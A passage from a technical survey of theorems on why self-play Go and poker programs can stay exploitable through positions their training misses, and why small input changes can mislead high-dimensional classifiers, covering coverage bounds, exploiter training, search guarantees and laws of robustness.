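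Self-play has no such source of answers, and a proof that good parameters exist doesn't imply that training will find them. Networks trained by self-play have failed to learn even fairly small versions of Nim, although a small network could represent the nim-sum rule.

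## Theorems on training that misses positions an opponent can reach

Even a network large enough to represent a perfect policy has to learn it from data, and self-play produces only some of the positions that an opponent can reach. A short inequality shows how much the missing positions can weaken the network's play.

### From a rare mistake to a certain loss

Let V(s) be the result that perfect play guarantees the program from position s. A mistake is a move that lowers this value, and ℓ(s) is the average amount by which the program's move in position s lowers it. In Go, ℓ(s) is 2 if the program always turns a win into a loss there, and 0 if it never does.

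The value starts at V, the value of the whole game, and ends at the actual result. Along the way, the program's moves can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and the opponent's moves can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The program's final shortfall is therefore the sum of its own losses minus whatever the opponent's mistakes gave back. Leaving out what the opponent gave back can only make the total larger, so against a best response:

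exploitability(π) ≤ Σ d_BR(s) · ℓ(s)

The sum runs over all positions where the program moves, and d_BR(s) is the average number of times per game that play reaches s against the best response. This calculation is a form of the performance difference lemma, a standard tool that *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) applies to imitation learning.

Self-play reaches the same positions with different frequencies, d_self(s). Let C be the largest ratio of d_BR(s) to d_self(s) among the positions in which the program errs. Then:

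exploitability(π) ≤ C · Σ d_self(s) · ℓ(s)

The sum is now the value the program loses through its mistakes per game of self-play. Training can make this loss very small, but C may be enormous.

Suppose a program playing the winning colour makes only one mistake, in a position that self-play reaches once in ten million games, and the mistake turns a win into a loss. This lowers the program's average self-play score by 2 × 10^-7, too little to detect from ratings or match records. If an opponent can force the position every time, C is 10^7 and the inequality gives an upper bound of 2 on exploitability. The program loses every game to that opponent, so the bound is exact.

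Ordinary moves can produce such a ratio. The program's own moves are equally likely in self-play and in the attack, so they cancel out, and the ratio depends only on how differently the opponent plays. Suppose the attacker makes ten moves, each of which the program's copy would choose one time in five. The whole sequence then occurs in about one in 9.8 million (5^10) self-play games, but in every game against the attacker. With 20 such moves, the ratio is about 10^14. In the 106 million games of KataGo's current training run, the ten-move sequence would come up about 11 times and the 20-move sequence almost certainly never. Only experiments can show how many appearances a network needs to learn from.

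If self-play never reaches a position in which the program errs, C is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. A program with an excellent self-play record could therefore still have an exploitable gap. The inequality doesn't prove that it must have one, because a network may generalise correctly to positions it wasn't trained on, and then ℓ(s) is zero there.

### Two games that look the same in the data

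Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that some kinds of missing data make a good guarantee impossible. An algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded games and has to produce a strategy for each player. Their proof uses two tiny games that differ in a single payoff:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
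| Row plays bottom | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one. In game 1 the equilibrium is top and left, with a payoff of 0.25. If the row player switched, the payoff would drop to 0, and if the column player switched, it would rise to 0.5. In game 2 the equilibrium is bottom and right, with a payoff of 0.75. If the row player switched, the payoff would drop to 0.5, and if the column player switched, it would rise to 1.

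Now suppose the data contain any number of examples of the other three combinations but none of bottom and left. The data cover the equilibrium of whichever game is being played but fit both games equally well.

Let the algorithm's row strategy play bottom with probability p, and its column strategy play right with probability q. In game 1 the row strategy has an exploitability of 0.25p, and the column strategy has at least 0.25q. In game 2 their exploitabilities are at least 0.25(1 − p) and 0.25(1 − q). These four numbers add up to 0.5, so the two strategies have a combined exploitability of at least 0.25 in at least one of the games. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a combined exploitability below 0.25, however many examples it has. Choosing p = q = ½ gives exactly 0.25 in both games.

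Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players take turns. If the row player moves first, the missing payoff is for the reply left to bottom. The data show that bottom does well against right, but not whether left refutes it. With these payoffs, the unavoidable combined exploitability falls slightly, to 2/9. A Go program faces the same problem if its copies always answer a certain move one way and the refutation is a different answer.

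In both games, the missing combination arises when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other departs from it. Unilateral coverage means that the data include every position and move that can arise this way, whichever player departs and whatever that player does. Cui and Du prove that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker version is, since leaving out even one such departure can make the problem unsolvable. They add that an entirely different condition might also work.

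Their algorithm succeeds by being pessimistic. It scores each of a player's strategies by assuming the worst wherever the data contain few examples, and picks the one with the highest score. Under unilateral coverage, the data show how the equilibrium strategy does against every reply, so that strategy's score is close to its true value. Any strategy with a higher score must be about as good or better, because its score already assumes the worst.

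With a single agent, the data need to cover only the optimal policy, because the agent can follow it without knowing what other choices lead to. In a game, the opponent can force play into positions that the data don't cover. The payoff table shows this difference. If the column player always played right, the row player would have a single-agent problem, and the data would contain both of the payoffs that matter, 0.5 and 0.75.

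A program that has settled on its equilibrium strategy and plays only against itself produces data that cover little beyond the positions reached in equilibrium play. Random moves and weaker games from early in training add some variety, but they are not guaranteed to include every departure from equilibrium.

The positive half of the theorem is of little direct use for Go, because the algorithm keeps a table of positions. In turn-taking games, the algorithm's combined exploitability is at most about √(C*·S·H³/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. n is the number of recorded games, S is the number of positions, H is the length of a game, and C* is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a position and a move, of how often one-sided departures produce the pair to how often the data contain it. With S around 10^170, no feasible n would make this bound useful. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026)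 points to similar guarantees for function approximators, which also require the data to cover one-sided departures. For learning from human preferences, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise treats this unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for any meaningful guarantee in zero-sum games.

### Copying a perfect player

Imitation learning shows the coverage problem especially clearly because the expert's play can be perfect. Bergerault and colleagues consider a learner that is given games between players who follow an equilibrium and trains a copy of each player to predict its moves. The imitation error, ε, is the difference between the copy's move probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the positions the expert reaches. The difference in any one position ranges from 0 to 2.

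If the copies play only each other, a small error ε lowers each player's result by at most nε/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of players and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With this discount, a game effectively lasts 1/(1 − γ) moves. With two players, 100 effective moves and ε at 10^-5, each player loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 100.

No such bound holds in general for exploitability. Even a copy with zero imitation error can be exploitable if the expert's games leave out some positions, because the copy can do anything in those positions. Bergerault and colleagues adapt an example in which a player who departs from the copied strategy gains an amount proportional to the length of the game. Their example is a cooperative game, but the same thing could happen in Go, where a copy might match a perfect program in every recorded position and resign in one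 that the records don't contain.

If the expert reaches every position, zero error guarantees an exact copy and therefore an equilibrium, but even a very small nonzero error guarantees little. For any ε above zero, the paper constructs a game with a crucial position that makes up at most ε/2 of the expert's play. A copy can get that position completely wrong, which counts as a difference of 2, and still have an imitation error of at most ε. The other player's best response then changes completely.

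The paper also proves that computing the lowest exploitability compatible with a given imitation error can be intractable, even when all the payoffs are known. The problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. But the proof uses games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The result does not carry over to zero-sum games given as a table of payoffs, where equilibria are easy to compute. The examples with missing and rare positions are more relevant to Go.

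When every player's expert strategy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to everything the others might do, a small imitation error does give a useful bound on exploitability, 2nε/(1 − γ)². In Go, a winning strategy is dominant for the winning colour because it beats every opponent. But to limit how badly a flawed copy of that strategy can lose, the theorem also needs a dominant strategy for the losing colour. That strategy would have to exploit every copy as well as any opponent could, which it can't do if a copy's only mistake is in a line of play that the strategy never enters.

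### Letting the program gather its own data

These impossibility results apply to a fixed set of data, whereas a self-play program keeps producing new games. In the two-game example, trying bottom and left once would show which game it is. Self-play can also correct its own weaknesses. If the opposing copy finds a profitable line, it plays that line more often, which adds more of the resulting positions to the training data, and the network learns to handle them.

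This works only if the copy finds the line. In AlphaZero-style programs, one network evaluates positions for both sides. If it wrongly rates a position as winning for Black, the copy playing White tends to avoid that position. Search can expose the mistake if the refutation is close enough, but otherwise both sides misjudge the position in the same way.

A separate opponent trained only to beat the current program need not share it. Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, prove that such an opponent can make learning reliable. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate functions for the value of each position and move, and repeats four steps:

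1. It picks the candidate that is most optimistic about the main player's result and gives the main player that candidate's equilibrium policy.
2. It uses all the data so far to compute an approximate best response to this policy, called the exploiter.
3. The main player and the exploiter play a game, which goes into the data.
4. The algorithm discards the candidates that fit the enlarged data poorly.

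Training stops when the optimistic estimate of the main player's result is close to a pessimistic estimate of its result against the exploiter. At that point, no opponent can exploit the main player much.

The number of games required is about H² · d · log(|F||G|) / ε², where ε is now the permitted exploitability on a scale from 0 to 1. F is the set of candidates, G is a second set that the algorithm uses to check them, and d is the Bellman-Eluder dimension, a measure of complexity. It is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which each one can reveal an error that none of the earlier ones revealed. The formula doesn't include the number of positions, so good coverage doesn't necessarily require seeing most of the game.

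For Go, the formula would still require a great many games. For the 200-megabyte network considered earlier, the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is 1.1 × 10^9. With games of 150 moves and ε at 0.05, the total is about 10^16 × d games, leaving out constants and the contribution of G. Even if d is 1, that is roughly 100 million times as many games as in KataGo's current run. Proven bounds of this kind are often much higher than necessary, so a real exploiter might need far fewer games.

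The theorem also assumes that one of the network's candidate functions closely matches the value of perfect play, and that others closely match the value of each candidate policy against its best response. The error must be small in every position, not just on average. The permitted exploitability grows by about H√d times the largest error, so with 150 moves and d equal to 1, a largest error of 0.0003 would add about 0.05. Because the theorem assumes that the network can represent these values, it does not address the capacity argument.

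A low d is a separate assumption. It holds for games in which the values depend linearly on a modest number of features, or in which a huge number of positions fall into a few equivalent groups. Without such structure, the paper's bound on d is roughly the number of position-move pairs, and the advantage over a table disappears. The theorem doesn't establish that d is low for neural networks playing Go.

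The algorithm needs few games but may need a lot of computing, because choosing the most optimistic candidate and computing the exploiter may both require searching an enormous set. Jin and colleagues leave an efficient version as an open problem. Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, develops a related, practical algorithm called Nash-DQN-Exploiter, which uses deep learning, and tests it on small table-based games and two-player video games. The guarantee does not automatically carry over to this algorithm, because a trained exploiter may miss weaknesses.

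Jin and colleagues also analyse a learner that cannot choose its opponent. They prove that it can do well against any opponent it faces, but point out that it cannot learn an equilibrium by playing only a very weak one. A strong opponent that never enters certain positions also leaves the learner untrained in them. Developers can address known weaknesses directly by starting some self-play games from problem positions, as KataGo's developers have done with positions from attacks.

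### Guarantees for programs that search

Other theorems show that a program combining a network with search is hard to exploit if the network's estimates are accurate enough.

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, proved an early result of this kind for a poker program that beat professional players over about 45,000 hands. Poker has hidden cards, so the value of a situation depends on how likely each player is to hold each hand. Before every move, DeepStack solves the next part of the game by repeatedly adjusting both players' strategies towards moves that would have earned more. Where its search stops, a network estimates what each hand is worth. If every estimate is off by less than ε and the program makes T rounds of adjustments, then:

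exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

More computing shrinks the second term, but only a better network shrinks the first. The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the game and may be large. One step of the proof multiplies the network's error by the number of separate subgames beyond the point where the search stops.

The proof requires the error to be small in every subgame and every round of adjustment, including situations that arise only because an opponent plays strangely. Training instead minimised the average error on randomly generated situations, ten million of them for the network used after the fourth shared card. On situations kept out of training, the average loss was 0.026 of the pot for that network and 0.034 for the one used after the third shared card. These averages do not limit the largest error. In the earlier example of a Go program with one mistake, the average loss per self-play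 game was 2 × 10^-7, but the program's exploitability was the maximum possible.

DeepStack's designers tried to cover unusual situations. They generated the players' possible hands to include combinations that might come up during the calculation, as well as those likely under good play. But the program considered only a few bet sizes so that it could play at normal speed, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the theorem. DeepStack still beat a simple attack called local best response, which chooses each move as if there would be no more betting. The same attack won more than three big blinds per hand against several older programs. A more sophisticated attack might do better against DeepStack.

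*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, a later program that learns from self-play instead of random situations. If the network's error is at most δ wherever the search stops, ReBeL's exploitability is at most proportional to δ. This guarantee is closer to the case of Go, because in games without hidden information ReBeL becomes an algorithm similar to AlphaZero.

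A second theorem explains how self-play could produce such accurate estimates. During training, one player at a time makes some random moves while the other keeps to its strategy. Brown and colleagues note that positions reachable only when both players depart from their strategies don't matter, which closely resembles the reasoning behind unilateral coverage. But the theorem replaces the network with an idealised memory, effectively a table, that never has to generalise. It stores the latest value for each situation encountered and returns zero for all others.

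Random moves also find long sequences very slowly. Suppose an attack on a Go program needs ten moves that a copy of the program would never choose. If the exploring player picks randomly from about 250 legal moves a tenth of the time, it has one chance in 2,500 of making each required move. It would play all ten about once in 10^34 games, so the guarantee of eventual coverage is correct, but training could not run long enough to achieve it.

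Training evenly on every position isn't practical either. Brown and colleagues compare training on random situations to learning Go by placing stones at random. In their test on a shortened version of poker, a network trained on random situations learned nothing useful, while self-play led to low exploitability. Some exploitability remained with real networks. In a version of Liar's Dice with two three-sided dice per player, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.017, compared with 0.002 for a table-based method that solved the whole game with the same number of iterations.

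*Student of Games* (2021) describes a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, and proves that its play converges to perfect play as computation and the network's capacity increase. This result holds in the limit, so every network of a fixed size could still have gaps.

For Go, accuracy in every position is an even stronger assumption than it sounds. A position's true value is either 1 or −1, so a network whose error is below 1 everywhere gives a positive estimate in every won position and a negative estimate in every lost one. A program that looks one move ahead and picks the move with the highest estimate will then never turn a win into a loss, so its exploitability is zero. The network needs this accuracy only in positions that the program evaluates in games an opponent could bring about, but that still means judging all of those positions correctly.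 If the error reaches 1 in even one of them, the estimate can have the wrong sign, and the guarantee no longer holds.

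## Theorems that small input changes can mislead any classifier in high dimensions

The geometric argument is that, in high dimensions, a network's mistakes lie close to almost every input. It rests on theorems about classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. In image recognition, the standard example, a greyscale image with d pixels is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a d-dimensional cube.

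Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their co-authors first demonstrated adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that a model gets wrong, in two papers in 2013. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which small changes to a photo's pixels change a network's answer from "ox" to "traffic light". Researchers proposed many defences, but others quickly broke most of them, which led Shafahi and colleagues to ask whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples.

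### Why almost every point is near a boundary

The simplest version of their theorem is about points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point is typically around 1/√d. In 1,001 dimensions, a random point is typically about 0.03 above or below the equator. Almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator, wherever the equator is drawn, so a half-sphere plus a narrow strip beyond its edge covers nearly the whole surface.

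The isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, the points within distance ε of it cover at least as much as the points within ε of a half-sphere. Distances here run along the surface. The share left out is at most

√(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

which shrinks exponentially as d grows. This is concentration of measure on the sphere.

Now suppose a classifier gives every point on the sphere a label. Pick a class c to which it assigns at most half of the sphere. With two or more classes there is always one. Let V_c be the highest density of that class anywhere on the sphere, as a multiple of the density of an even spread. The theorem says that a random member of class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

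1 − V_c · √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2)

The proof is short:

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a share of √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere is within ε of those points.
3. A member of class c is safe only if it belongs to the share left over.
4. The class is nowhere more than V_c times as dense as an even spread, so the probability of a safe member is at most V_c times that share.

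Let ε be 0.1, about 6% of the typical distance between two random points. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has a V_c of 1, so the bound is 62% in 101 dimensions and 99.6% in 1,001. But the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to this class, so it misclassifies at least half of the class even without any input changes. A class that fills exactly half of the sphere is a fairer test. Its V_c is 2, and the bounds are 24% and 99.2%.

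The proof depends only on how much of the sphere the classifier assigns to each class, so the theorem still applies to a larger or better-trained network.

### Perfect classifiers and rare errors

The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of the sphere and the classifier labels every point correctly. In 1,001 dimensions, a step of 0.1 is still enough to move most northern points across the equator, where the classifier correctly gives them the southern label.

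Whether this counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compare three definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The classifier's answer on the changed input must differ from its answer on the original input under the first, from the original input's true class under the second, and from the changed input's true class under the third. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true class. A perfect classifier is guaranteed to have no adversarial examples only under the third definition. Shafahi and colleagues use the second.

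Under the strictest definition, concentration of measure still puts rare errors close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of a 1,001-dimensional sphere. Then the points within 0.091 of an error must cover at least half of the sphere. If they covered less than half, the remaining points would cover more than half, and the points within 0.091 of those would cover more than 99%. That larger set would have to include some errors, which contradicts the fact that the remaining points are all more than 0.091 from any error. Extending the set of points near an error by another 0.1 covers at least 99.6% of the sphere, so almost every point is within about 0.19 of an error. If the classifier errs on only one point in a million, the distance is still only 0.26.

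Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same two-step extension to study an attacker who tries to force one particular wrong label. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the additional change this requires becomes negligible in relative terms as the number of dimensions grows.

### From spheres to images

For images, which lie in a cube, Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound. In the form corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the probability is at least

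1 − U_c · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U_c is the highest density of the class in the cube, again as a multiple of an even spread. For a class that fills half of the cube evenly, U_c is 2, and at least 98.6% of its members are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. This figure is the same in any number of dimensions, while the cube's diagonal grows as √d. A small colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and a diagonal of about 55. Spread evenly, a move of distance 1 changes each number by only 0.018.

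The result depends on how the attacker is limited. If the attacker may change up to 150 of the 3,072 numbers by any amount, a separate bound gives at least 99.7% for the same class. If the attacker may change every number but only by a small amount, the theorem's bound is so weak in high dimensions that it guarantees almost nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets come close to matching this weak bound, so a better proof would not strengthen it much.

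### When a class occupies very little space

All of these bounds assume that no class is too dense anywhere. On the sphere in 1,001 dimensions, with ε at 0.1, the bound falls to zero once V_c reaches 237. A class can easily exceed that, even when it is spread evenly over a round cap that reaches 85 degrees from its centre, five degrees short of a half-sphere. Such a cap covers only about 0.3% of the surface, so V_c is about 340 and the bound gives no guarantee.

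An empty bound does not show that the class is safe. Even if the classifier assigns the whole half-sphere to the class, more than 70% of its members are within 0.1 of the edge.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They support this with MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b² without adding any information. They prove that if every classifier for the original images is vulnerable to changes of size ε with some probability, every classifier for the enlarged images is vulnerable to changes of size bε with the same probability, and vice versa. The distance between any two images also grows by a factor of b, so the best possible robustness is unchanged relative to those distances.

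Networks trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the enlarged digits than on the originals. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, largely removed this difference. The size of change these adversarially trained networks could withstand doubled when the images grew from 28×28 to 56×56 pixels and doubled again at 112×112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. The extra weakness under ordinary training therefore came from the training rather than the geometry.

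A second comparison used two image collections with ten classes each and almost the same dimension. Digits of 56×56 pixels have 3,136 numbers each, and the CIFAR-10 photos of animals and vehicles have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photos, which makes their classes less concentrated. They could not measure the concentration directly, so this explanation is plausible but not proved.

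### Robust classifiers for concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that concentration, which gets around the earlier theorem, is also necessary for robustness. Suppose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and a classifier gets all but a share δ of them right even after any change of size ε. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its members in a region of volume at most C · e^(−dε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, every class is concentrated in this way, with Kδ in place of δ.

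Small input changes can mislead classifiers in high dimensions because most of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its edge. A robustly classified input must be at least ε from the edge of its class's region. In d dimensions, removing everything within ε of the edge of a ball of radius 1 leaves a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has (1 − ε)^d of the original volume. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem implies that no region inside the unit ball keeps a larger share of its volume. In 1,000 dimensions, with ε at 0.1, at most 2 × 10^-46 of the region's volume is left, and a classifier can be robust on nearly all of a class only if nearly all of the class lies there.

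Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could concentrate in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. All but a share δ of each class's members must lie in that class's own region, and at most a share γ of its members may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Under this condition, they construct a classifier that fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs. It assigns each class its own region plus a margin of ε, minus any parts within ε of another class's region.

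They also build an example on the sphere for which the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound. One class surrounds a point P, with its members' distances from P distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The density of this class has no upper limit near P, so V_c is infinite. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If the classifier draws its boundary at a distance of 0.1 from P, a change of 0.01 can mislead it on only a tenth of the first class.

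A boundary at a distance of 0.75 does far better, since no change of up to 0.6 can mislead the classifier on any member of the first class. In 1,001 dimensions, such a change can mislead it on fewer than one in 10^11 members of the second class, because so little of the sphere is close enough to P for the change to cross the boundary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed here, because the first class is too dense and the second covers more than half of the sphere.

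The general construction proves that a robust classifier exists but does not show how to learn one. Pal and colleagues give a practical method for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces. It approximates an input as a combination of a few training examples and predicts from their labels. The method uses the same examples throughout a calculable region around the input, so no change within that region affects the prediction.

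They tested the method on MNIST against randomised smoothing, a standard defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They found changes that defeated smoothing within the regions where their own method guarantees its answer. Smoothing also guaranteed its answer for some changes that their method did not cover. The method's guarantee may be less useful elsewhere, because real images need not lie near flat surfaces.

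### Higher resolution in practice

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether more detailed images are more concentrated or less. They used photos of vegetable seeds, photos of food and pictures from ten AI image generators, and shrank each image to several resolutions. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box containing all its images. They expressed this volume as e^(−λd), so a larger λ means the class occupies less space.

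The average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. At the higher resolution, the box has a volume of about 10^-35,000, compared with 1 for the cube of all possible images. The other two collections followed the same pattern. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees something only if π times the mean squared change per number is larger than about λ. For typical attacks, that product is at least 2,000 times too small.

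These boxes may understate how much space the classes occupy, because the researchers produced at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering only 300 original photos of each kind of seed. Still, λ is very far from what the theorem requires.

Concentrated classes could in principle allow robust classifiers, but the networks in the study became easier to attack as resolution rose. The researchers trained 192 networks of four types, with and without defences, at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. They measured the mean squared change needed to mislead each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and over 20 for AI-generated pictures.

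Those factors lie between two theoretical extremes. The number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if an attacker could always succeed by moving the same total distance, as the cube theorem suggests for spread-out classes. If the added pixels had only repeated the old ones, as in the enlarged digits, the best achievable robustness would not have changed by this measure.

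The experiment does not show why vulnerability rose, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. Attacks on particular networks also don't prove that a better classifier is impossible.

Some evidence suggests that networks can be vulnerable whatever the data look like. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that for any fixed input, if the network's parameters are chosen at random, then with high probability some relatively small change to the input flips the network's answer. The theorem covers networks with random parameters, as at the start of training, but not trained networks.

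### The law of robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may need a great many parameters to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result about how many parameters a network needs to fit training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a network outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker must move an input by at least 2/L to switch the output from one to the other.

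Suppose there are n training examples with d numbers each, and the network has p parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, any network that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow must have

L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters can fit n labels, but L is then at least around √d. Keeping L constant requires around nd parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

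- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and the network fits some of that noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.
- The parameters are not enormous, and small changes to them have a limited effect on the output.

The proof resembles the counting argument about coin-toss markings of a game's positions. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, 1 or −1, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, either the set of inputs where it equals 1 or the set where it equals −1 must have a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit the data, the function must take that rare value on roughly half of the n examples, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent. A network with p parameters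 can express roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least around nd/L².

This result concerns how many parameters a smooth solution needs, and such solutions exist. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a small bump at each training input, with a height equal to that input's label. Random points in high dimensions are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap, so L stays constant. The function takes n(d + 1) numbers to describe, which nearly matches the lower bound.

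The noise assumption is essential. If the labels follow a simple smooth rule, a small network may be able to fit them all smoothly. The theorem also doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts fitting noise.

A high Lipschitz constant doesn't mean that most inputs have adversarial examples, because it measures only the function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The steep parts may then be extremely rare.

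They also make what they call highly speculative estimates for real images. MNIST has 60,000 training images. If its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law implies that a robust classifier needs roughly 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10^5 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 × 10^6. For ImageNet, which has 14 million photos, they estimate 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time.

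In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the isoperimetry assumption and require only that inputs have limited size. The bound weakens to L ≥ √(n/p), which leaves open the possibility that about n parameters are enough. They point out that networks with 10^7 to 10^8 parameters can robustly fit ImageNet's training images, whereas the larger estimate was for good robust models in general.

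Wu and colleagues also prove that, however large the network, any function that fits the noise must have an L of at least about n^(1/d), ignoring constants. This bound is very weak in most practical cases. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, n^(1/d) is 1.01. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of examples is more than exponential in the number of dimensions, so that noisy examples with conflicting labels crowd together.

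### Robustness on new inputs

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that resisting attacks on new inputs, called robust generalisation, can require a vastly larger network than fitting the training data smoothly. The paper considers two classes that are at least 2ε apart and an attacker who can change an input by less than ε. A perfectly robust classifier always exists, since it can give each point the label of the nearer class. Networks can robustly classify N training examples in d dimensions with about N·d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

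For new inputs, however, some pairs of classes require a network whose size is exponential in d. This is true even of some classes that a single flat boundary separates perfectly. The proof builds such classes from a grid:

1. Divide a flat surface through the middle of the cube into a grid with about 1/(2ε) points along each of its d − 1 directions.
2. Move each grid point very slightly up or down, according to an arbitrary list of choices.
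3. Put the raised points in one class and the lowered points in the other.

The original flat surface separates the two classes, so an ordinary classifier needs only about d parameters. But an attacker can push any point back onto the surface. A robust classifier must still classify the point correctly there, where only its position in the grid shows whether it was raised or lowered. The classifier therefore has to reproduce the arbitrary list.

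With ε = 0.1 and d = 101, the list has 5^100 entries, or about 8 × 10^69. Li and colleagues show that for some lists, a network needs at least about (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters to get its error under attack below a certain constant. Here that is about 4 × 10^11 parameters, ignoring constants. The result assumes that the data do not heavily under-represent any part of the two classes.

The theorem describes the worst case over classes. A list that follows a simple rule might need only a small network, as with the markings of a game's positions. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size explains why real image classifiers resist attacks much better on training images than on new ones. The theorem is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't show that real image classes resemble the difficult grids.

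Real data may also vary in far fewer ways than the number of pixels suggests. Researchers have compressed MNIST's 784 pixels to about ten numbers with little loss. Li and colleagues study classes that lie on a suitable curved surface of k dimensions, where the attacker must also stay on the surface. They prove that a robust network exists whose size is exponential in roughly k · log d instead of d, so a much smaller network is enough when k is small. They also prove that some pairs of classes on such surfaces require a network size exponential in k.

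Bubeck and Sellke described the relationship between their law and robust generalisation as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly connects the two for networks that fit noise. No function can have an average squared error below the noise level, σ², on new data, so a function whose training error is below σ² must do worse on new data than on its training data. A small attack can't reduce a smooth function's training accuracy by much, so the gap remains when both sets of data are attacked.

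For example, suppose the noise level is 0.25 and the training error is 0.16. If attacks can change the output by at most 0.05, the training error under attack is at most (0.4 + 0.05)², or 0.2025. The error on new data is at least 0.25, so it exceeds the training error under attack by at least 0.0475. The guarantee disappears when attacks can change the output by 0.1 or more.

More and colleagues then ask how steep functions must be for such a difference to be possible. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, their bound grows as n^(1/d), just as Wu and colleagues' does. For only the functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the size of the attack, and for a fixed attack size it eventually stops growing as the number of examples increases.

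The bound applies to squared error and does not depend directly on the number of parameters. It therefore can't show how large a network must be to generalise robustly, or whether enlarging one would help.

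## Whether the high-dimensional theorems apply to board games

A Go network also receives its input as a long list of numbers, so small changes might mislead it too, but the numbers vary less freely than the length of the list suggests. AlphaGo Zero's network takes 17 grids of 19×19, or 6,137 zeros and ones, which show each player's stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that these numbers depend heavily on each other, because successive positions usually differ by a single stone. The 361 points of the board are a better guide to how much the input can vary.

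### How a board differs from an image

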